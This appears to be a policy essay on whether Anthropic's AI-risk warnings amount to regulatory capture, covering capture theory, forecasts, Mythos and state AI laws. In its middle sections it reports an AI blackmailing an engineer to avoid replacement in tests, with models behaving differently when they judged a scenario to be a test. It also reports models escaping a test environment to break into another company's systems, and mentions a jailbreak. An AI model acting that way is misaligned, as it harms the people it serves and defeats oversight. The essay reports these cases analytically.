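Suppose the small firm had been making a profit of $8 million a year. The law turns this into a loss of $2 million, and the firm closes. Customers who used to spend $60 million a year there move to the large firm, which keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving them. The large firm earns an extra $18 million, pays $10 million for its safety plan, and ends up $8 million ahead. If customers brought it only $30 million of business, it would earn $9 million and lose $1 million overall. It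 could also gain by raising prices. If customers stayed, an increase of 0.2% would cover the cost of the plan, and anything above that would be profit.

With the exemption, the small firm pays nothing and survives. The large firm still pays $10 million and wins none of the small firm's customers, so it has raised its own costs but not that competitor's.

The large firm could still benefit in other ways. The medium firm pays 2.5% of its revenue, and might close if its profits were thin. The threshold also discourages growth. A firm with revenue of $299 million and a profit margin of 8% would need about $125 million in extra revenue to pay for the plan, so it might choose to stay small or sell itself to the large firm. And if the large firm already publishes a plan voluntarily, the law costs it almost nothing extra, so even a little harm to the medium firm could make the law profitable for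 the large one. An exemption is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it also matters which firms are just above the threshold and what the large firm would have spent anyway.

This arithmetic leaves out the public's benefit from the safety plans. If the plans reduced the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point a year, they would be worth $100 million a year on average, far more than they cost. The law would then be worth having even if it closed the small firm and enriched the large one.

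Real laws can have this mixture of effects. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large drug makers can afford more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their high costs led many smaller banks to exit.

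### What counts as proof

Stigler thought one should infer a law's purpose from who gained and who lost, and these effects are easier to observe than purposes. But almost any rule moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss make this objection in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), taking it from the economist Roger Noll.

Carpenter and Moss discuss a case close to the argument about AI. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed they liked that the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss replied that the standard might also have lasted because American laws are hard to change or because the public supported it. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*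 mentions laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence as other reasons a policy may favour some interests over others.

Carpenter and Moss therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which capture occurs when regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say anyone alleging capture should first define the public interest in a way that others could disprove. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss admitted that this standard may miss some real cases, but thought false diagnoses were far more common.

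The hardest step is showing that a law departs from the public interest. Engstrom (2013) pointed out that any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgment about what would have happened otherwise. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about what a good AI law would look like, and so about whether a given law departs from it. Sacks and Anthropic could agree on what a law costs and still disagree about whether it resulted from capture.

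Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced it. Suppose a well-designed law would be worth $100 million a year to the public. If a company's lobbying cuts that to $60 million, the capture is weak, and the sensible response is to fix the law. If the lobbying leaves the public $20 million a year worse off than with no law, the capture is strong. Someone who wants to abolish a law because of capture needs to show that the capture is strong.

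Companies can also capture policy by getting rules removed. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture, and think most of the recent alarm about capture has been about it. One of their examples is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss add that deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own, because voters have had a say. Showing capture requires the same evidence whether rules are added or removed, so a company that lobbies to override state AI laws should face the same questions as one that lobbies to pass them.

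### Lobbying, sincere advocacy and captured officials

Some writers define capture much more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that standard, a charity that persuaded a legislature to ban lead paint would have captured that legislature. The definition may be useful for studying influence, but it is too broad to base an accusation on. Lobbying leads to capture only if it works and the public loses as a result.

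Sincere advocacy can also make money. A company that makes smoke alarms might campaign for a law requiring one in every home because its managers believe that alarms save lives. If they are right, the law benefits both the company and the public, so it is not capture. If the alarms turn out to be useless, the law makes people pay for something that doesn't help them. Carpenter and Moss would still not call that capture, because the company did not knowingly push the law away from the public interest. Sacks probably would, since he said in March 2026 that Anthropic's motives made no difference.

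A captured official has come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. A bribe or the hope of a job may be involved, but neither is necessary. The law professor James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for officials who have absorbed an industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. A captured official can help companies just by not enforcing existing rules. Sacks's complaint is mainly about laws passed by state legislatures, so looking for captured regulators would miss most of it.

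### The four tests

Taken together, these sources suggest four questions to ask about any law that a company has supported:

1. Influence: did the company change whether the law passed or what it requires?
2. Private gain: is the company better off with the law than it would be without it?
3. Public loss: is the public worse off than it would have been without the company's influence?
4. Intent: did the company seek the gain knowing that it would come at the public's expense?

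One can check the first three without knowing anyone's motives. Drafts and lobbying records show what a company asked for and what it got. Compliance costs, prices and the number of firms that close or never start show who gained. The public's loss is harder to measure because one has to estimate the harms that the law may have prevented. If the evidence supports all three, the law serves the company at the public's expense because the company shaped it, which is a serious problem even if everyone involved meant well.

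Showing intent requires different evidence. Internal documents would be best, but outsiders seldom see them, so they usually have to look for a pattern in the company's positions. If the company supports rules that hurt its competitors and opposes equally useful rules that would hurt itself, it is probably acting in its own interest. If it supports rules that burden it more than its competitors, self-interest is a weaker explanation, though the company may be seeking goodwill or trying to avoid stricter rules.

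Intent to capture a regulator amounts to capture only if it has an effect. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railway regulator. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would come to share the railways' point of view. Carpenter and Moss note that his letter, which historians have often quoted as proof that the railways captured the commission, shows only what one person with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. An equally frank memo from an AI company would be a very good reason to distrust the company, but showing capture would still require examining the law.

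Sacks's original accusation needs all four tests, because he alleged a strategy. His milder version of March 2026 needs only the first three.

### Research on capture in AI policy

There are good reasons to expect capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* lists fast technical change, the industry's superior knowledge, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. Lawmakers who know they do not understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator, and notes that capture can happen without corruption. It adds that AI threatens the income of other established groups, such as lawyers, universities and media companies. These groups might also want to influence a regulator, and their interests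 would often conflict with those of AI companies.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. Experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers take up, in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. They mentioned industry influence over academic research in ten and control of the information that policymakers receive in nine. They mostly feared that companies would use this influence to get weak regulation or none, which is roughly the opposite of what Sacks alleges. But they also worried about rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. A critic could apply that concern to Anthropic by arguing that it has drawn lawmakers' attention to catastrophes and away from more ordinary harms. The interviews are two years old, and they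 record what experts believed about capture, which is weaker evidence than a study of particular laws.

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), points in a similar direction. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and looks for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits. It found 249 instances. The argument that most often accompanied them, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles. The list has an entry for playing down a technology's risks but none for exaggerating them, although "hyping technologies" comes close. The totals are therefore of little use for testing Sacks's theory.

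An article can add to the figure of 249 without any evidence that the public lost, because Birhane and colleagues count lobbying itself as a mechanism of capture. Two people separately labelled each of the 100 articles. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35, then they settled their differences by discussion. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their work is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a count of cases where capture succeeded.

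*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) more directly tested one of these methods, in which companies are sometimes said to overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. The study used a language model to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Adjusted for length, comments from businesses cited less evidence than those from other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture the process.

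This counts against one route to capture, but a company can also talk to legislators in private or help to draft a bill. Tran and colleagues studied federal agencies, whereas Sacks's accusation is about state laws. They also cite Yew and Judge, who argued that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. If so, a company could use safety talk to avoid binding rules. Sacks accused Anthropic of using it to obtain them.

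## Were Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering?

A company can benefit from a warning that is true. The warning is fear-mongering only if the company made up the danger or never checked whether it was real. Anthropic's warnings about AI raise three questions: whether the company believes them, whether the evidence supports them, and whether the company uses them to sell products or gain power.

Sacks and his supporters talk mostly about the sales and power Anthropic gains from its warnings. This is the easiest part of the accusation to show, but it settles the least, because an AI company can benefit from almost any statement about AI. Even a warning that AI is dangerous implies that it is powerful, and customers pay for powerful technology. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Amodei had centred Anthropic's brand on safety and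 transparency, so the company clearly benefits from its warnings. The accusation holds only if Anthropic also doesn't believe its warnings or the evidence doesn't support them.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. In July 2025 Amodei said on a podcast that he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer", Fortune (2025) reported. He said his father's death drove both his hurry to build useful AI and his warnings about it. This is weak evidence, because he would presumably deny being insincere either way. Stronger evidence is that he and Clark were already writing about misbehaving AI agents in 2016, when neither of them had a chatbot to sell. Their general worry is therefore probably sincere, but they could still be exaggerating particular dangers.

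### The forecast about office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 20%. Sacks disagreed the next month at an Amazon conference in Washington. He said it was "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace pieces of one, according to KION, a California television station.

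Fortune (2025) reported that by August, Sacks was describing a future in which startups build specialised products on top of a few general models. He thought this would leave plenty for people and small companies to do.

Amodei's forecast was a judgement about where the technology was heading, with no published model to support it. It is also hard to prove wrong, because he said AI "could" do this and the period he gave runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

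The best recent figures come from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report lists AI as a possible cause.

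This fits the direction of Amodei's warning, since a company that can do junior work with software would probably stop hiring juniors before it fired anyone. But the scale is far smaller than he described. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 20% unemployment would mean roughly 34 million out of work. The figures also cover white-collar jobs at every level, so they do not show how many of the missing jobs were entry-level.

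AI probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few employers could have replaced anyone with it. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. AI may explain more of the later part of the gap than the earlier part, but a single total cannot show that. If "one year" is taken seriously, the forecast was wrong. The five-year version could still prove right, but the evidence for it is suggestive at best.

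Anthropic's own leaders did not all endorse the forecast. When the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark about it in March 2026, Clark disagreed with it because the outcome was "a choice that we can make". *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026) also quotes him as saying that big changes in employment take a long time to filter through the economy. Clark argued that if AI did destroy jobs in one place, it would be making a lot of money in another, and society could spend some of that money on more teachers and nurses. If Anthropic were running a co-ordinated scare campaign, it would probably have told Clark, a co-founder, to support the chief executive's forecast.

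Amodei later softened the warning. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that by August 2026 Amodei was saying AI would multiply output rather than destroy jobs. Ma adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar turn, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing is suspicious, but it is hard for Sacks to explain, because if frightening forecasts attracted money, Amodei would have had every reason to repeat this one just before the share sale.

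The forecast works as a sales pitch to employers, who would pay a great deal for software that could do half of their junior office work. But it has little to do with regulatory capture. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks and does not protect office jobs, so alarm about unemployment would be an indirect way to get it passed.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that described an experiment. Researchers told the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it invented emails. The emails revealed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the plan. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

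A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) extended this to 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and models from OpenAI and xAI did so in 80%.

The obvious objection is that the researchers contrived the blackmail scenario. They put a threat, a secret and a deadline into a handful of emails, as a thriller writer would, and a language model is trained to continue text plausibly. The system card acknowledged that the scenario left Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and that Claude preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to managers, when these were available. Lynch and colleagues wrote that they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

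One of their results makes the objection less convincing. They sorted Claude's runs by whether the model had written in its reasoning that the situation was real or that it was a test. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If Claude had just been playing along with an obviously staged scenario, one would expect the opposite. This isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not accurately reflect how it arrives at its answer.

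Like a crash test, the experiment shows what can happen but very little about how often it happens. The evidence supports Anthropic's narrow claim that leading models would sometimes harm people to avoid replacement, even though nobody had told them to. It does not show that an office using Claude had a 96% chance of trouble, or any other particular chance. People who repeated the number without the scenario spread unjustified alarm, but Anthropic had published the scenario and its limits alongside the number.

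The result was mixed as marketing. Anthropic's own model tied for the worst score, which few companies would advertise. A model capable of scheming might impress some investors, as a cynic could argue, but it seems less likely to appeal to a corporate customer deciding whether to let Claude read the company's email.

Anthropic has since reported that its newer models do not resort to blackmail in this test. This is reassuring if training changed their behaviour, but less so if they have learned to recognise the test, a possibility Clark's essay had raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

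More worrying behaviour has also occurred outside invented scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Nobody was blackmailed, but the incident is better evidence than the emails were for the general worry that an AI system may do serious harm while pursuing a task.

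### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations because, it said, the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Those organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

The announcement alarmed people beyond AI safety researchers. The Information reported that models like Mythos worried everyone from bank executives to intelligence agencies and upended Trump's AI agenda. Quartz noted that Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase all said they were using Mythos in their own security work, and argued that such endorsements are harder to manufacture than a press release. That is true, but companies with early access to a restricted product also have some reason to speak well of it.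 Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* was more skeptical. It placed the announcement somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution, and reported that Techdirt's industry contacts had described the tool as useful but not magical.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished between two skills that the headlines had treated as one. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a mistake in a program, such as a missing check on the length of a password. The second is exploiting it, which means working out how to use that mistake to take control of the computer.

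Epoch found a jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. On that trend, a model with this skill would have been due around November 2026. Epoch found it unclear whether the model was much better in practice at discovering flaws. Anthropic was therefore right about exploitation, the more dangerous skill, but there was weaker support for the more popular story that the model could find bugs nobody else could.

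Later results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, make the April warning more credible. Mythos was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest practice network in every run they completed. That network had no deliberately planted way in, and the median cost for the newer model was $168. The conditions favoured the attackers, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, a government laboratory got these results with a competitor's products, so Anthropic's marketing cannot explain them.

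Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* argued that Mythos's ability to find flaws in decades-old software showed that AI chief executives had been honest when they warned of new risks. Mythos does show that the warnings about hacking were largely correct, but the executives could have given them without believing them.

The restriction is better evidence that Anthropic believed its warnings, since the company gave up sales to most of its customers for about two months. But scarcity can also build demand, so an honest safety measure would have looked much the same from outside as a clever product launch. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed suspicious requests to a weaker model, and Techdirt put its price per token at twice the previous level.

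### Sacks on marketing and panic

Sacks said in April 2026, soon after he left his White House job, that Anthropic habitually used fear to market its products. But he accepted that Mythos's hacking ability was a threat people had to take seriously. This position is sensible, and it narrows his accusation considerably, because showing a habit takes several examples and he had just exempted the warning that got the most attention.

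The three cases partly support Sacks. The one-year version of the jobs forecast went well beyond the evidence, the blackmail percentages were easy to misread, and the Mythos warning mostly held up. This record suggests that Anthropic has probably overstated some dangers, but it has not repeatedly raised false alarms.

In June, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Techdirt reported that Sacks defended the decision and accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few known, minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Sacks had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the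 dangers of AI, but he was now treating the same kind of model as a threat to national security while Anthropic played down the risk.

Sacks could reconcile the two positions by saying that Anthropic exaggerates danger when that helps sales and minimises it when safety measures would reduce them. That would be a more damaging theory than the original one, and the events of June are the right sort of evidence for it. But it holds only if Anthropic was wrong about the jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon researchers' report, said it would help defenders more than attackers and called the government's response "a complete overreaction". Anthropic had given her the report, which is a reason for some caution about her view but only a weak argument against it.

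By September, warnings about AI were drawing more attention. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. His post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had drawn about a million in two days. Amodei then said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "We need to slow down" and that the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long.

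Sacks made his "becoming a panic" remark to CBS News the same week. Panic is a different charge from fear-mongering because it describes the audience rather than the speaker. People can panic about a real danger, and the number of people who read a post doesn't affect whether it is right. Sacks had a fair point that public attention had grown much faster than the evidence, since nothing that happened between February and September made extinction a hundred times more likely.

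Coxon's criticism does not fit well with the theory that the warnings are marketing. He criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, and did so as he was leaving a company that was about to sell shares. People who give up a job like that to repeat a warning almost certainly believe it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, similarly left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk. Their sincerity is not direct evidence of Amodei's, but it shows that people with no product to promote share these fears.

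### Why Anthropic does not shut down

In October 2025, Keith Rabois argued on X that if Anthropic believed what it said about safety, it could close down and lobby afterwards. His remark appears in *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, a reworded copy of a CNBC story. Thompson put a politer version of the argument to Clark. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, so Thompson asked why American law should let private companies build AI for profit when it does not let them build nuclear weapons.

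Clark answered that AI is like a factory that turns out cars, scooters and nuclear weapons together, and that companies should work with the government to remove the weapons and sell the rest. His example was Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, on tests of what its models know about nuclear technology. His answer explains how a private company might handle a dangerous product, but not why a company that fears the product should be making it.

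Anthropic's answer to that is that its success pushes rivals to match its safety standards, which it calls a "race to the top". If Anthropic closed, its customers would move to OpenAI or Google within weeks, and other companies would still build the dangerous models, with one fewer cautious developer among the leaders. Anthropic would also have less influence on legislators, who listen to companies that know what the next model can do.

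Rabois's argument leaves out how Anthropic itself changes the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe if Anthropic closes. Anthropic should stay open if doing so would lower that chance to 9%, and close if staying open would raise it to 11%. Someone could therefore be terrified by the 10% and still reasonably carry on, so Anthropic's decision to keep building AI is weak evidence that it doesn't believe its warnings.

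The same calculation shows why Anthropic's reply is weak. Nobody can measure the difference between 9% and 11%, and the people who estimate it for Anthropic would lose fortunes if their estimate went against the company. Every competitor can make the same argument. OpenAI's founders also thought it better for careful people to build powerful AI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they no longer trusted the result.

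A cautious company has options besides closing down or racing. It could study existing models, buy access to its rivals' systems, or stay a few months behind the leaders. Some critics who are far more worried about AI than Rabois ask Anthropic to say under what conditions it would stop. Their question is better than his because an answer would commit the company to something outsiders could check.

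Dubach, an investment blogger, wrote that Anthropic had become the most aggressive frontier company at scaling up its models. He suggested comparing how fast its safety practices spread to rivals with how fast dangerous capabilities spread. There is some evidence that the safety practices have spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted written safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's, and Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks in 2026 and classed an unreleased model as a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. But the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which would have embarrassed any company into action. Meanwhile, OpenAI's models surpassed Mythos at hacking within eight months. Dangerous capabilities seem to be spreading faster than safety practices, and Anthropic helped to set that pace.

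### Whether the warnings turned the public against AI

The complaint that gloomy talk was souring Americans on AI predates Anthropic's 2026 warnings. In November 2025, Sacks blamed a "doomer industrial complex" of effective altruists and their funders, according to Fortune (2025). A student who writes about the movement told the magazine that it was much less unified than Sacks described. The following January, Sacks said that pessimism could cause the country to lose the AI race (Bove, 2026).

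The argument became personal in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Kahn reported that Baker accused Amodei of contributing to the public's negative view of AI. Baker said this had increased opposition to new data centres, was making business difficult for AI companies, and could cause America to lose its lead. He wanted Amodei to present a more positive picture. The two also argued about regulation.

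Amodei replied on X, accepting that the public disliked AI but saying he did not think that he or any other AI leader who warned about risks was the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. He said that ordinary people have suspected for decades that companies, governments and the technology industry are always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He argued that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look like another deception, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

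According to Ma, he also complained that his essays give equal weight to benefits and risks, while short clips on social media pick out the gloomy parts. The essays do give equal weight to both, but he could have expected people to share his prediction that half of junior office jobs will disappear. His best concession was that the industry, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on its big promises, which he called the most accurate criticism of AI companies.

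Polls show that AI is unpopular. In an NBC News survey in March 2026, AI's net favourability (the share who view it positively minus the share who view it negatively) was minus 20, Thompson wrote. That was lower than the rating of every politician in the survey and of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

The causes of public concern about AI are harder to identify, but the timing helps. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% in August 2023 and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

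Almost all of the rise therefore came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, two years before Amodei's jobs forecast. The June 2025 survey, taken just after the forecast, shows no further increase. Platformer cites a separate Pew finding that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Pew asked that question in August 2024, so Amodei's interview cannot have caused the answers.

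His 2025 remarks therefore didn't start the trend, but earlier warnings from AI leaders may have contributed to it. Hinton left Google in May 2023, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction the same month, in the middle of the jump. A poll can't separate the effect of those warnings from that of people trying ChatGPT and wondering about their jobs. The Pew figures also stop before Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's post, any of which may have changed opinion since.

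Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offered an explanation closer to Amodei's. Most people find AI only modestly useful, like a slightly better search engine, while many of those who build it fear that it could destroy humanity. People who face that risk, and perhaps a data centre nearby, in exchange for a small benefit have a reasonable complaint regardless of what Amodei says in interviews.

Baker's criticism is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because if Anthropic's warnings make business difficult for AI companies, they are a poor way to market AI. Both men could be right only if the warnings hurt the industry as a whole but helped Anthropic, for instance because a bank that is nervous about AI prefers to buy from the company that sounds most careful. Anthropic's sales, which Kahn says had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, are consistent with this. But Anthropic also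 sold popular coding tools, and nobody has shown that customers chose them out of fear.

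## Did Anthropic cause the state AI laws?

In his first post, Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for the wave of state AI regulation. That would be true only if most of the bills, or at least the most important ones, would not exist without Anthropic. Supporting some bills is not enough, because endorsing a bill a week before it passes may change nothing, and a company that did a sixth of the work alongside five other groups is only a contributor.

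Sacks could also have been referring more broadly to Anthropic's campaign against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. If the moratorium failed because of Anthropic, the company would share responsibility for every state AI law passed since.

### What the state laws are about

State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 144 of them, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, divides the 144 by what they require:

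| What the law does | Laws passed in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Places specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI | 28 | 19% |
| Requires nothing of anyone (for example, sets up a study group) | 27 | 19% |
| Limits only the government's own use of AI | 22 | 15% |

Two of the 28 laws that bind private companies are about frontier safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They were the only frontier safety laws that year, and they make up 1.4% of all the state AI laws counted.

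These categories don't separate out children or discrimination. Hayden (2026) covered both in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a review of 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. He found 26 laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, ten on chatbots (some with special protections for minors), and 26 on automated decisions, including discrimination, in areas such as hiring and insurance. Only 33 of the 276 laws, in 12 states, placed specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI.

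The bills that lawmakers introduced follow a similar pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) focuses on rules for industry. Of the 2025 bills it covers, 14.6% concerned government use, 11.7% automated or high-risk decisions, 3.8% chatbots and 2.9% frontier or foundation models. Adding the separate "AI safety" category to frontier or foundation models, a generous count, brings their share to about 8%.

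In 2026 lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. By 1 July states had passed 109 AI laws, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. None of the 109 was a full frontier safety law, though Connecticut had passed a narrow provision that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Illinois added a full frontier safety law on 6 July. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported that California passed several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas later in the year.

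Trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law. For 2025, *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counted 159, while MultiState counted 144. Frontier AI laws make up between 1% and 2% of the total on either count, so the disagreement makes no difference here.

The growth in state bills also started too early for Anthropic to have caused it. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 86 bills aimed at private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). MultiState's count of all AI bills more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Anthropic first intervened prominently in a state bill in July 2024, when most legislatures had finished for the year. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much better explanation, because it made legislators across the country worry about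 AI at the same time.

In March 2026 Sacks complained that fifty states were going in fifty directions, and cited 1,200 bills. He was right that there were many bills, and a startup with customers in many states does have to keep track of them. But if those bills are the frenzy, Anthropic had little to do with it, because nearly all of them concern subjects on which it did not lead.

The claim could still be true of the most important laws. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier laws have about 20% of the country's people but roughly 40% of its AI market, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). A developer of a large model can't realistically avoid all three states. Anthropic also worked hardest on these laws.

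### California

The first major frontier AI bill was SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that did not.

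Anthropic was ambivalent. In July 2024 the company said it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. Anthropic objected to letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, and to creating a state agency to oversee frontier models. Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

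This history is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation. California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill stricter than SB 53, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it and Anthropic offered only lukewarm support in a letter near the end. Wiener and his allies therefore did not need Anthropic's help to come up with the idea of regulating frontier models or to win votes for it. Anthropic used the influence it did have to weaken the bill.

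After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a better approach. Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a smaller bill with whistleblower protections. In July, after the group had reported, he added the requirement to publish safety protocols. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group.

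Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the legislature's final vote. It said its support followed "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from SB 1047. It was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

Anthropic played a larger part than the date of its endorsement suggests, since Amodei has said that the company proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller firms. The endorsement may also have helped persuade Governor Newsom, who had been the obstacle in 2024, because he could now point to a leading Californian AI company that wanted him to sign, though nobody can measure how much that mattered. But Newsom had commissioned the expert report on which Wiener based the new bill, so a veto would have meant rejecting much of his own group's advice. SB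 53 would probably have become law in some form without Anthropic, perhaps with a different threshold.

### New York and Illinois

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The legislature passed it in June 2025. Anthropic had taken no official position at the time, and Clark, its head of policy, was saying publicly that the bill looked too broad and might put smaller companies at risk. Anthropic could therefore hardly have been principally responsible for the bill.

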